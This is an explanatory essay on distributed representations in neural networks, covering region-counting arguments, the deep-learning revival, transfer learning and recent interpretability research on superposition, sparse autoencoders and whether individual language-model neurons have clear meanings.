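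Kernel methods also need many more examples as the number of dimensions grows. For a wide class of them, matching the accuracy that n examples give in one dimension takes about n^((4+d)/5) examples in d dimensions. If 100 examples are enough in one dimension, about 10,000 are needed in six dimensions and 100 million in sixteen. However, d here is the number of ways the data vary, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels in an image.

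Bengio and LeCun gave an example closer to real images, in which two 25-pixel motifs can appear independently at various places in an image of a million pixels. If there are 1,000 possible places, a kernel machine needs a template for each of the million pairs of places, and comparing an image with all of them takes 10¹² steps. Separate detectors for each motif at each place take 2 × 25 × 1,000 = 50,000 steps. Sharing each detector among a thousand different pairs accounts for only a factor of 500 in this reduction, because it cuts the number of units from a million to 2,000. The remaining factor of 40,000 comes from connecting each detector to 25 pixels instead of a million, which builds in the designer's knowledge about images.

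### Ten planes and 1,024 regions

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, turned such cases into a general count. A learner that handles each region of the input separately, such as a decision tree or a Gaussian kernel machine, needs a number of weights proportional to the number of regions. A learner with N features that vary independently can distinguish up to 2ᴺ regions, because each feature takes part in many of them. (Hinton's overlapping zones gave coarse coding its precision in the same way.)

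The exact number depends on the geometry. Suppose each hidden unit turns on when the input lies on one side of a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. With n boundaries in d dimensions, the number of regions is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n boundaries. In two dimensions it is easy to check. The first line cuts the surface into two regions. The second crosses it and cuts both, which makes four. The third passes through three regions and makes seven. The tenth adds ten, for a total of 56.

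| Dimensions of the input | Regions from ten dividing planes | Regions from ten one-region units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 10 |
| 3 | 176 | 10 |
| 5 | 638 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 |

Ten units that are either on or off have 1,024 possible patterns. If each unit switches on at one side of a plane in the input space, all the patterns can occur only when the input has at least as many dimensions as there are units. In two dimensions, where the planes are lines, at most 56 can occur. In ten dimensions, 110 numbers describe the ten planes, while giving each of the 1,024 regions its own unit, with a centre of ten numbers, would take 10,240.

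A network that can distinguish the regions may still give wrong answers in some of them. For example, an output unit that adds up ten on–off features has ten weights and a bias. Eleven well-chosen examples determine these eleven numbers, and the network then gives answers for the other 1,013 combinations of features. These answers are right only if each feature contributes the same amount whatever the other features are. If the correct answers follow no pattern, any learner needs an example from every region.

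LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the advantage of distributed codes depends on the data having "an appropriate componential structure". The 1986 example about apes depended on the same condition, since sharing units helps only if apes that share units also like similar foods. Kernel machines also rely on an assumption, that similar inputs have similar answers. Bengio and LeCun pointed out that no learning method works well on all possible data, so the dispute was over which assumption suits images, speech and language.

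### What more layers add

The same number of units can create many more regions if they are in several layers. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Within a region of inputs where the same units are on, the network computes a weighted sum, so the number of regions measures how complicated its output can be.

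Montúfar and colleagues explained the effect of layers as folding. In a simple example, an input x lies between 0 and 2, and two units have activities max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1). As x increases, the first activity minus twice the second rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so the inputs 0.3 and 1.7 both give 0.3. The next layer responds to both inputs in the same way, so a boundary at one also appears at the other.

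Five units can fold a strip of input values into five segments that lie on top of one another. If a network has two inputs and five first-layer units for each, the first layer can fold 25 squares of the input space onto a single square. A second layer of ten units can cut that square into up to 56 regions. The same cuts appear in all 25 squares, so the network can have up to 1,400 regions.

| Layers of ten units | Regions the layered network can reach | Maximum for one layer with as many units |
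|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 56 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 211 |
| 3 | 35,000 | 466 |
| 4 | 875,000 | 821 |

Most of these regions are copies. The four-layer network has only 371 weights and biases, including those of an output unit, so it cannot set its output independently in each of the 875,000 regions. Montúfar and colleagues suggested that this rigidity may help deep networks to generalise, because what a network learns in one region also applies in the matching regions. Here too, this helps only if the data repeat in a matching way.

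### How many regions trained networks use

The figures in the table come from weights that a mathematician chose. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) studied ordinary weights in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*. They proved that a straight line through the input space of a network with random starting weights crosses, on average, a number of regions proportional to the number of units, however the units are layered. In their experiments, the number of regions was about equal to the number of units. When they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, reaching a test accuracy of 95–98%, the number of regions fell slightly, rose again and stayed close to its starting value.

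They also showed that the special constructions are fragile. A network of 34 ReLUs can produce a sawtooth with 1,024 teeth, but most of the teeth disappeared when they added a little random noise to its weights. A unit creates many regions only if its total input crosses its threshold repeatedly as the input changes. That requires large or finely coordinated weights, which are unlikely at the start of training and seem hard to learn.

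*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), by the same two researchers, extends the result to more dimensions. On a two-dimensional slice of the input, the typical number of regions is about half the square of the number of units, whatever the depth. A network of 40 units in four layers would therefore have about 800 regions, not 875,000, which is about as many as a single layer of 40 units would have. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that sufficiently small changes to the weights in their constructions do not reduce the number of regions, so random weights have some chance of producing as many, though they conceded that the chance might be very small.

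Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks on digits with random labels, which a network can only memorise. The number of regions still stayed close to its starting value. A network that has memorised random labels does no better than chance on new images, yet it has about as many regions as one that classifies digits well, so the number of regions cannot explain why only one of them generalises. Extra regions could even make memorising easier.

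It is unclear whether shallow networks fail because they cannot express the right function. Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana found that a shallow network can often learn to imitate a trained deep one, so the advantage of depth may lie partly in which functions training finds. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton wrote that deep networks often generalise better than shallow ones with the same number of weights. They believed this was because each layer combines the features of the layer below in many different ways.

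### Training one layer at a time

The revival began before most of these theorems. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research had brought together Hinton's group in Toronto, Bengio's in Montreal and LeCun's in New York, and around 2006 they found a way to train deep networks. A first layer of hidden units learns features from which it can reconstruct the input, much as the encoder network did in 1986. The activities of these units become the input to a second layer, which learns the same way. After training several layers, the researcher adds output units and adjusts the whole network by back-propagation.

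Only the last step needs labelled examples, so this pre-training helped most when labels were scarce. In 2006 Hinton's group misclassified 1.25% of the test images in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, where support vector machines had misclassified 1.4%. This ended the support vector machines' lead, but by only 15 images out of 10,000.

Speech recognition gave stronger evidence. In 2009 two graduate students pre-trained deep networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which made training 10 to 20 times faster, and slightly beat the best existing results on a small benchmark. On one larger test, a Microsoft system then got 18.5% of words wrong, compared with 27.4% for an older type of model trained on the same 309 hours of speech. By 2012 Google was using a deep network for voice search on Android phones.

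Pre-training soon became unnecessary for large labelled data sets, mainly because of ReLUs. The slope of the S-shaped function is never more than 1/4, so passing an error signal back through five layers of such units can shrink it to less than a thousandth of its size, ignoring the weights. An active ReLU has a slope of 1, so it does not shrink the signal.

### The 2012 image-recognition result

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators built. Its 2012 competition used over a million of them, in 1,000 categories. A program made an error when the right category was not among its five guesses. A convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton cut the best error rate from 26.1% to 15.3%, and computer-vision researchers quickly abandoned their hand-designed features.

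LeCun and colleagues attributed the 2012 result to efficient use of GPUs, ReLUs, extra training images made by distorting the originals, and dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training so that no unit can rely on particular other units. They did not list distributed codes, which the competing systems also used. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent counted the standard hand-designed method, which sorts many small patches of an image into types and tallies the types, as a distributed code. The 2012 result is therefore evidence for learning features in many layers, but it provides little evidence on whether distributed codes are better than local ones.

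The revival also owed a great deal to data and hardware. According to *Deep Learning for AI*, the winning network was basically the kind LeCun had been developing for many years. He had trained convolutional networks with back-propagation since 1989, so the ideas alone did not persuade computer vision researchers for more than twenty years. More data and faster chips were available to every method, but kernel machines were poorly suited to using them. A machine that compares all pairs among a million images has to make half a trillion comparisons, whereas the computation in each training step of a network does not grow with the number of images. Learned shared features were probably necessary for the revival, and large data sets and GPUs made them work well.

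The 2015 *Nature* review gave distributed codes a more central place. It credits them with two exponential advantages, one from new combinations of features and one from adding layers. It also credits the 1986 *Nature* paper with first showing that a network can learn features for symbols. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber disputed the review's account of history in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. He objected to the word "forsaken", pointed out that GPU-trained convolutional networks had won a traffic-sign contest in 2011, and complained that the three authors "heavily cite each other".

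### Representation learning and transfer

By 2012 the search for good learned codes was called representation learning, and the first conference devoted to it took place in 2013. Bengio, Courville and Vincent defined its aim as finding representations that make it easier to build classifiers and other predictors. They wanted a code to separate the factors underlying the data, such as an object's shape and the light falling on it, so that predictors for later tasks could use whichever factors were relevant.

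The meaning of "distributed representation" also widened. *Empirical Evaluation and Theoretical Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) notes that Hinton's concept was more than a list of numbers from a trained model, but follows the newer practice of using the term for any learned feature vector. It also associates "local" with features that experts design, which is wrong in the 1986 sense because hand-written features, such as Hinton and Shallice's, can also form a distributed code.

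The main practical attraction of a learned code is transfer, which means using what a network learned on one task to do another. Representation-learning methods won two transfer contests in 2011, and the winner of one used layer-by-layer pre-training. That year, Ronan Collobert and colleagues published a system that used one set of word vectors for several language tasks, including labelling parts of speech and finding names. It approached or beat the best specialised programs and ran much faster.

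Jonathan Baxter had worked out the economics of this in the 1990s, in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Internal Representations* (2019), which he later posted online. Suppose several tasks share a representation, and each adds a small output stage of its own. If b measures the cost of learning the representation and a the cost of learning an output stage, the number of examples needed for each of n tasks grows roughly as

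a + b/n

With a = 10 and b = 1,000, a task learned alone needs about 1,010 examples, while 100 tasks learned together need about 20 each. A further task needs about 10, because it can reuse the learned representation. The first 100 tasks need about 2,000 examples in total, nearly twice as many as one task alone, but these come from many sources of data. The saving disappears if the tasks have no useful representation in common.

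In 2025, Redhardt, Akram and Schug tested when networks find such common parts. They found that large networks can handle new combinations of parts if training covers enough combinations. They also proved that the number of units required grows only in proportion to the number of parts, while the number of possible tasks grows exponentially, as in the argument about regions. When their networks succeeded on new combinations, a weighted sum of the hidden activities was enough to identify the parts of a task.

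In the same year, Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate the vectors of one text model into those of another without matched pairs of texts. This is possible only if the two models arrange meanings in similar ways. The result suggests that part of what a model learns reflects the structure of language and the world more than the details of its training, which would help explain why its vectors are useful for other tasks.

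However, good performance does not guarantee a code that transfers well. Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2025) compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. One network in each pair came from a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites over many generations. The other was trained to reproduce the finished picture by gradually correcting its errors. In the bred networks, changing one weight could open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the trained networks, similar changes mostly distorted the picture, because the code scattered each part of the skull over unrelated units. These networks were tiny and each drew a single picture, so they are weak evidence about large models trained on many tasks.

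## Single neurons or patterns in present-day networks

The 1986 work left unsettled whether a single unit in a distributed pattern has a meaning of its own, and the networks that scattered the parts of a skull over unrelated units raise the question again. Sejnowski and Rosenberg looked for an answer in the 80 hidden units of NETtalk. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, now ask the same question about language models with hundreds of thousands of hidden units, called neurons. They want to check what a model is computing instead of relying on what it writes.

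A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and passes it through a series of blocks. Each block contains attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of the 1986 kind with one hidden layer, whose units are called neurons. Each neuron computes its activity from the stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that activity and adds the result to the stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the stream has 4,096 numbers per token, and the 32 blocks have 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. The numbers in the stream have no thresholds, so, as in Saxe and colleagues' linear network, there is no particular reason for any one of them to have a meaning of its own. Neurons do have thresholds, so researchers had more reason to expect each one to mean something.

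In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concluded from cases like this that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

### Five features in two units

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic gave the first full account of why this might happen in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In their account, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction, meaning a particular list of activities over the units. When the property is present, the network adds that list, multiplied by the property's strength, to the units' activities. If every feature's direction were at right angles to all the others, a network could hold only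 as many features as it has units. In superposition, the network stores more features than it has units by using directions that overlap slightly.

Their toy network squeezes five features x through two hidden units and then tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a bias. Suppose the five directions point to the corners of a pentagon, 72° apart, each with length 1.203, and b is −0.447. If only feature 1 is on, with strength 1, its total is 1.447 and the totals for its two neighbours are 0.447. The bias reduces these to 1 and 0. The totals for the other two features are negative, so the ReLU sets them to 0, and the network recovers all five values exactly from two units.

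If features 1 and 3 are on together, the sum of their directions points in the direction of feature 2. The network then outputs 0.447 for feature 2, which is absent, and 0 for the two that are present. This is the same kind of confusion as the chimpanzee and the tiger that looked like a gorilla and a house cat.

Superposition therefore helps only if features rarely occur together. The table compares the pentagon with two other arrangements, assuming that each feature is independently on or off and that all five matter equally. One arrangement gives two features a unit each. The other puts four features in opposite pairs, so that a unit's positive activity stands for one feature and its negative activity for another. The guess for a feature without a direction is always its average value. The numbers are the average squared error, summed over the five features.

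| How often each feature is on | Two features, one per unit | Four features in opposite pairs | Five features in a pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Elhage and colleagues' trained network moved through the same arrangements, although its features varied in strength and importance. It represented two features when all five were always active, four when each was active a fifth of the time, and all five when each was active a tenth of the time.

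Hinton and colleagues had set the same condition for coarse coding in 1986, because their wide zones worked only if few features were present near one another. But in coarse coding, nearby dots share units and usually need similar responses, so the overlap is useful. The five features in the toy network are unrelated and share units only because they seldom occur together, so any overlap is a drawback. The closer precedent in the 1986 chapter is the spelling network, in which 200 unrelated words could share a middle unit as long as each feature of meaning was rare.

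Real networks have many more dimensions than the pentagon's two. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64 of their length. If k other features are on at full strength, their overlaps add noise of about √k/64 to the feature being read. The noise is about 16% of the signal with 100 other features on, and as large as the signal with 4,096.

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, as in the pentagon, where units respond to several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If two features have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both units respond to both features, but there are no more features than units, and a change of axes separates the features perfectly. So a neuron like the one for cats and cars is not by itself evidence that the network represents more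 features than it has neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, the features exist but no single neuron shows them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to find them. Like the encoder network of 1986, it has to reproduce its input x, here the activity of one layer, through a layer of hidden units. But its hidden layer is much wider than the input, and a penalty keeps most of it off:

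f = ReLU(Ax + a)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ**d**ᵢ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Each hidden unit fᵢ is a candidate feature with direction **d**ᵢ, and the list of directions is the dictionary. A larger λ leaves fewer features active at once but makes the copy x̂ less accurate. An autoencoder with five hidden units could find the corners of the pentagon from the activities of the toy network's two units.

Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. A person rated, on a scale up to 14, how well an explanation fitted the activity of features and neurons. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

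Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers set it to ten times its highest normal activity, the model described itself as the bridge, which shows that the feature affects what the model writes. For 82% of the features they examined, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

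That last result supports the view that a concept is a pattern over many units. But the neurons could still have clear meanings. The unit for "large" in the table of four animals has one, and it is also only weakly correlated with being a tiger.

### What the autoencoders miss

An autoencoder's copy is not exact, so researchers replace the original activity with the copy and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI estimated about a tenth for their 16-million-feature autoencoder on GPT-4. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several autoencoders, which can worsen the model's predictions further.

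The dictionaries are also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. About 65% of its 34 million features never turned on in a sample of ten million tokens.

Some of what an autoencoder finds in a network comes from the autoencoder itself. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues found features that looked general but had gaps. A feature for words beginning with S, for example, might stay off for "short" because the dictionary also had a feature for that word, and training favors using one feature over two. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same data from different starting weights, and only about 30% of the features matched. The common summary scores also poorly distinguish an autoencoder trained on a real language model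 from one trained on a transformer with random weights. An explanation can therefore fit a feature well even when the network learned nothing that corresponds to that feature.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activity detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on autoencoder features, and gave autoencoders lower priority. Anthropic's team has also changed direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, instead of on breaking models down completely into interpretable parts. Lindsey attributed the change to the growing need to catch and explain misbehaviour, not to any conclusion about superposition.

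The assumption that features are directions is also in dispute. A 2024 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explained that the essential part of this assumption is linearity, meaning that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A feature may occupy more than one dimension, as the days of the week do when a model arranges them in a ring. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested addition and scaling by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activity to change its behaviour. Adding one vector at four different strengths steered a model towards four different tasks, including writing with a negative tone. Two other vectors each produced one behaviour, but their sum produced a third, unrelated one.

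Hewitt found these vectors by searching for ones with the desired effects, so the model may not use them in ordinary text. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good reason to regard the vectors from autoencoders as more natural. The experiments don't settle whether some features are linear, but they show that a network's response to one strength of a vector can't be inferred from its response to another. This weakens conclusions drawn from steering, including those from the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

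### The return to single neurons

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable, but in 2026 several groups questioned that premise. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) began from Smolensky's point in the 1986 PDP volumes that a network's concepts need not line up with its units. They found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects, a task that Elman's network had learned in 1991.

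Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, a circuit in which a car neuron passed its signal to a set of dog neurons. The 2020 team thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that nobody has published another circuit of the right shape.

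Cammarata also retrained the network with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the improved version. Cammarata repeated this over a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in smaller networks were coarser, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. They did not combine unrelated things, although superposition predicts this when a network has too few neurons.

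In language models, Cammarata separated each neuron's positive and negative activity, calling each sign a pole. In many current models, a neuron's activity is the product of a gate, which determines how far the neuron is open, and a weighted sum, which can be positive or negative. The neuron can therefore add its vector to the stream or subtract it. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons.

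The figure depends on several choices. A neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two clean poles, though it has two jobs. Cammarata acknowledged that the figure also depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single thing. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts it as one job with offshoots, but a stricter judge could count two. The claim that most neurons don't combine things at random is better supported than the figure.

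In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLPs. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activities to zero on each pass through the model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then described what each neuron did. Using a description, another model, acting as judge, could tell text on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom mentions the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the judge had to guess the neuron's strong activity token by token, and its guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

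Tigges and colleagues conceded that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, citing a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes. They also found that the descriptions fit less well when activity was weaker.

### One neuron, one John

The work at Goodfire was mainly about what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires in text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John, so the neuron looks polysemantic from that description.

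A neuron always adds the same vector, apart from its sign and size. If that vector served two unrelated features, the neuron would push the model towards both whenever it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted push. Shone and Dunlap looked for such double contributions and found them in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. These results are evidence against superposition among neurons, but they depend on a tool that translates vectors into words, which could miss a concept that no word expresses.

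Their result on facts is more directly relevant to the 1986 definition. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so no single neuron stored the fact. But most of those neurons represented concepts related to it.

The John neuron fits Hinton's way of judging a unit by the set of things that activate it. That set includes a password program and an evangelist, which seem arbitrary as a topic but make sense together for predicting the next word.

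In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

### How many neurons a word needs

Most of the published objections concern how far the results generalize. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire had used and suggested trying nonsense, malicious prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The descriptions would be most useful on such unfamiliar text.

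inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and counted the neurons each model had to keep for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues had studied also looked less sparse when inneratom-ai counted an MLP that every token passes through and that the original test had left untouched. It then kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12% if one ranked all the neurons together.

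These counts limit how specific the neurons' functions can be. If the largest Gemma 3 model keeps 21.5% of its neurons for each token, the average neuron is kept for about one token in five. A neuron that mattered only for the *Titanic*, one of Cammarata's examples, would be kept far less often. So either many neurons have very broad functions, or the model relies on weak activity that short descriptions don't cover. inneratom-ai did not test the 90% figure itself, which would require people or models to relabel the neurons.

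The counts also show that a network of readable neurons can be thoroughly distributed in the 1986 sense. In the table of four animals, every unit has a plain label, yet every animal except the chimpanzee and the house cat needs more than one active unit. Gemma 3 uses hundreds of thousands of neurons for one token, and each neuron is used for many tokens. The 2026 findings are evidence against a different idea, that a unit in a distributed pattern has no meaning by itself, but mainly for strongly active MLP neurons. They don't support the grandmother cells that neuroscientists argued over, because a single readable neuron is not enough to represent a person or a fact.

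Cammarata and Elhage's group therefore agree that things share neurons but disagree about which things do. In Cammarata's account, when a network has too few neurons, they group related things more coarsely, as the apes share units in the 1986 example. In the superposition account, such a network also groups unrelated things that rarely occur together.

### Crowding in the residual stream

Even if every neuron had one clear function, superposition would remain elsewhere in the network. The 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B all write into a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, about 112 neurons for each dimension, so their vectors have to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs it more, and that superposition in both places would create too much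 noise, which would probably take more resources to correct than the superposition saved. Linsefors also points to a method from Goodfire that breaks a model's weights into working parts and found fewer parts than the MLPs have neurons.

Other researchers still hold that the neurons are in superposition too. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) started from that view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, and described a problem that would remain even if every neuron or feature were perfectly clear. Two unrelated parts of a network can write to and read from overlapping directions in the stream, so their weights multiply to give a large connection. These interference weights are useless or harmful to the model, but someone reading the weights could mistake them for part of its computation. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to study them,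 and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether the effect helps. The crowding that Hinton and colleagues measured with dots on a square therefore also limits what a person can learn from the weights.
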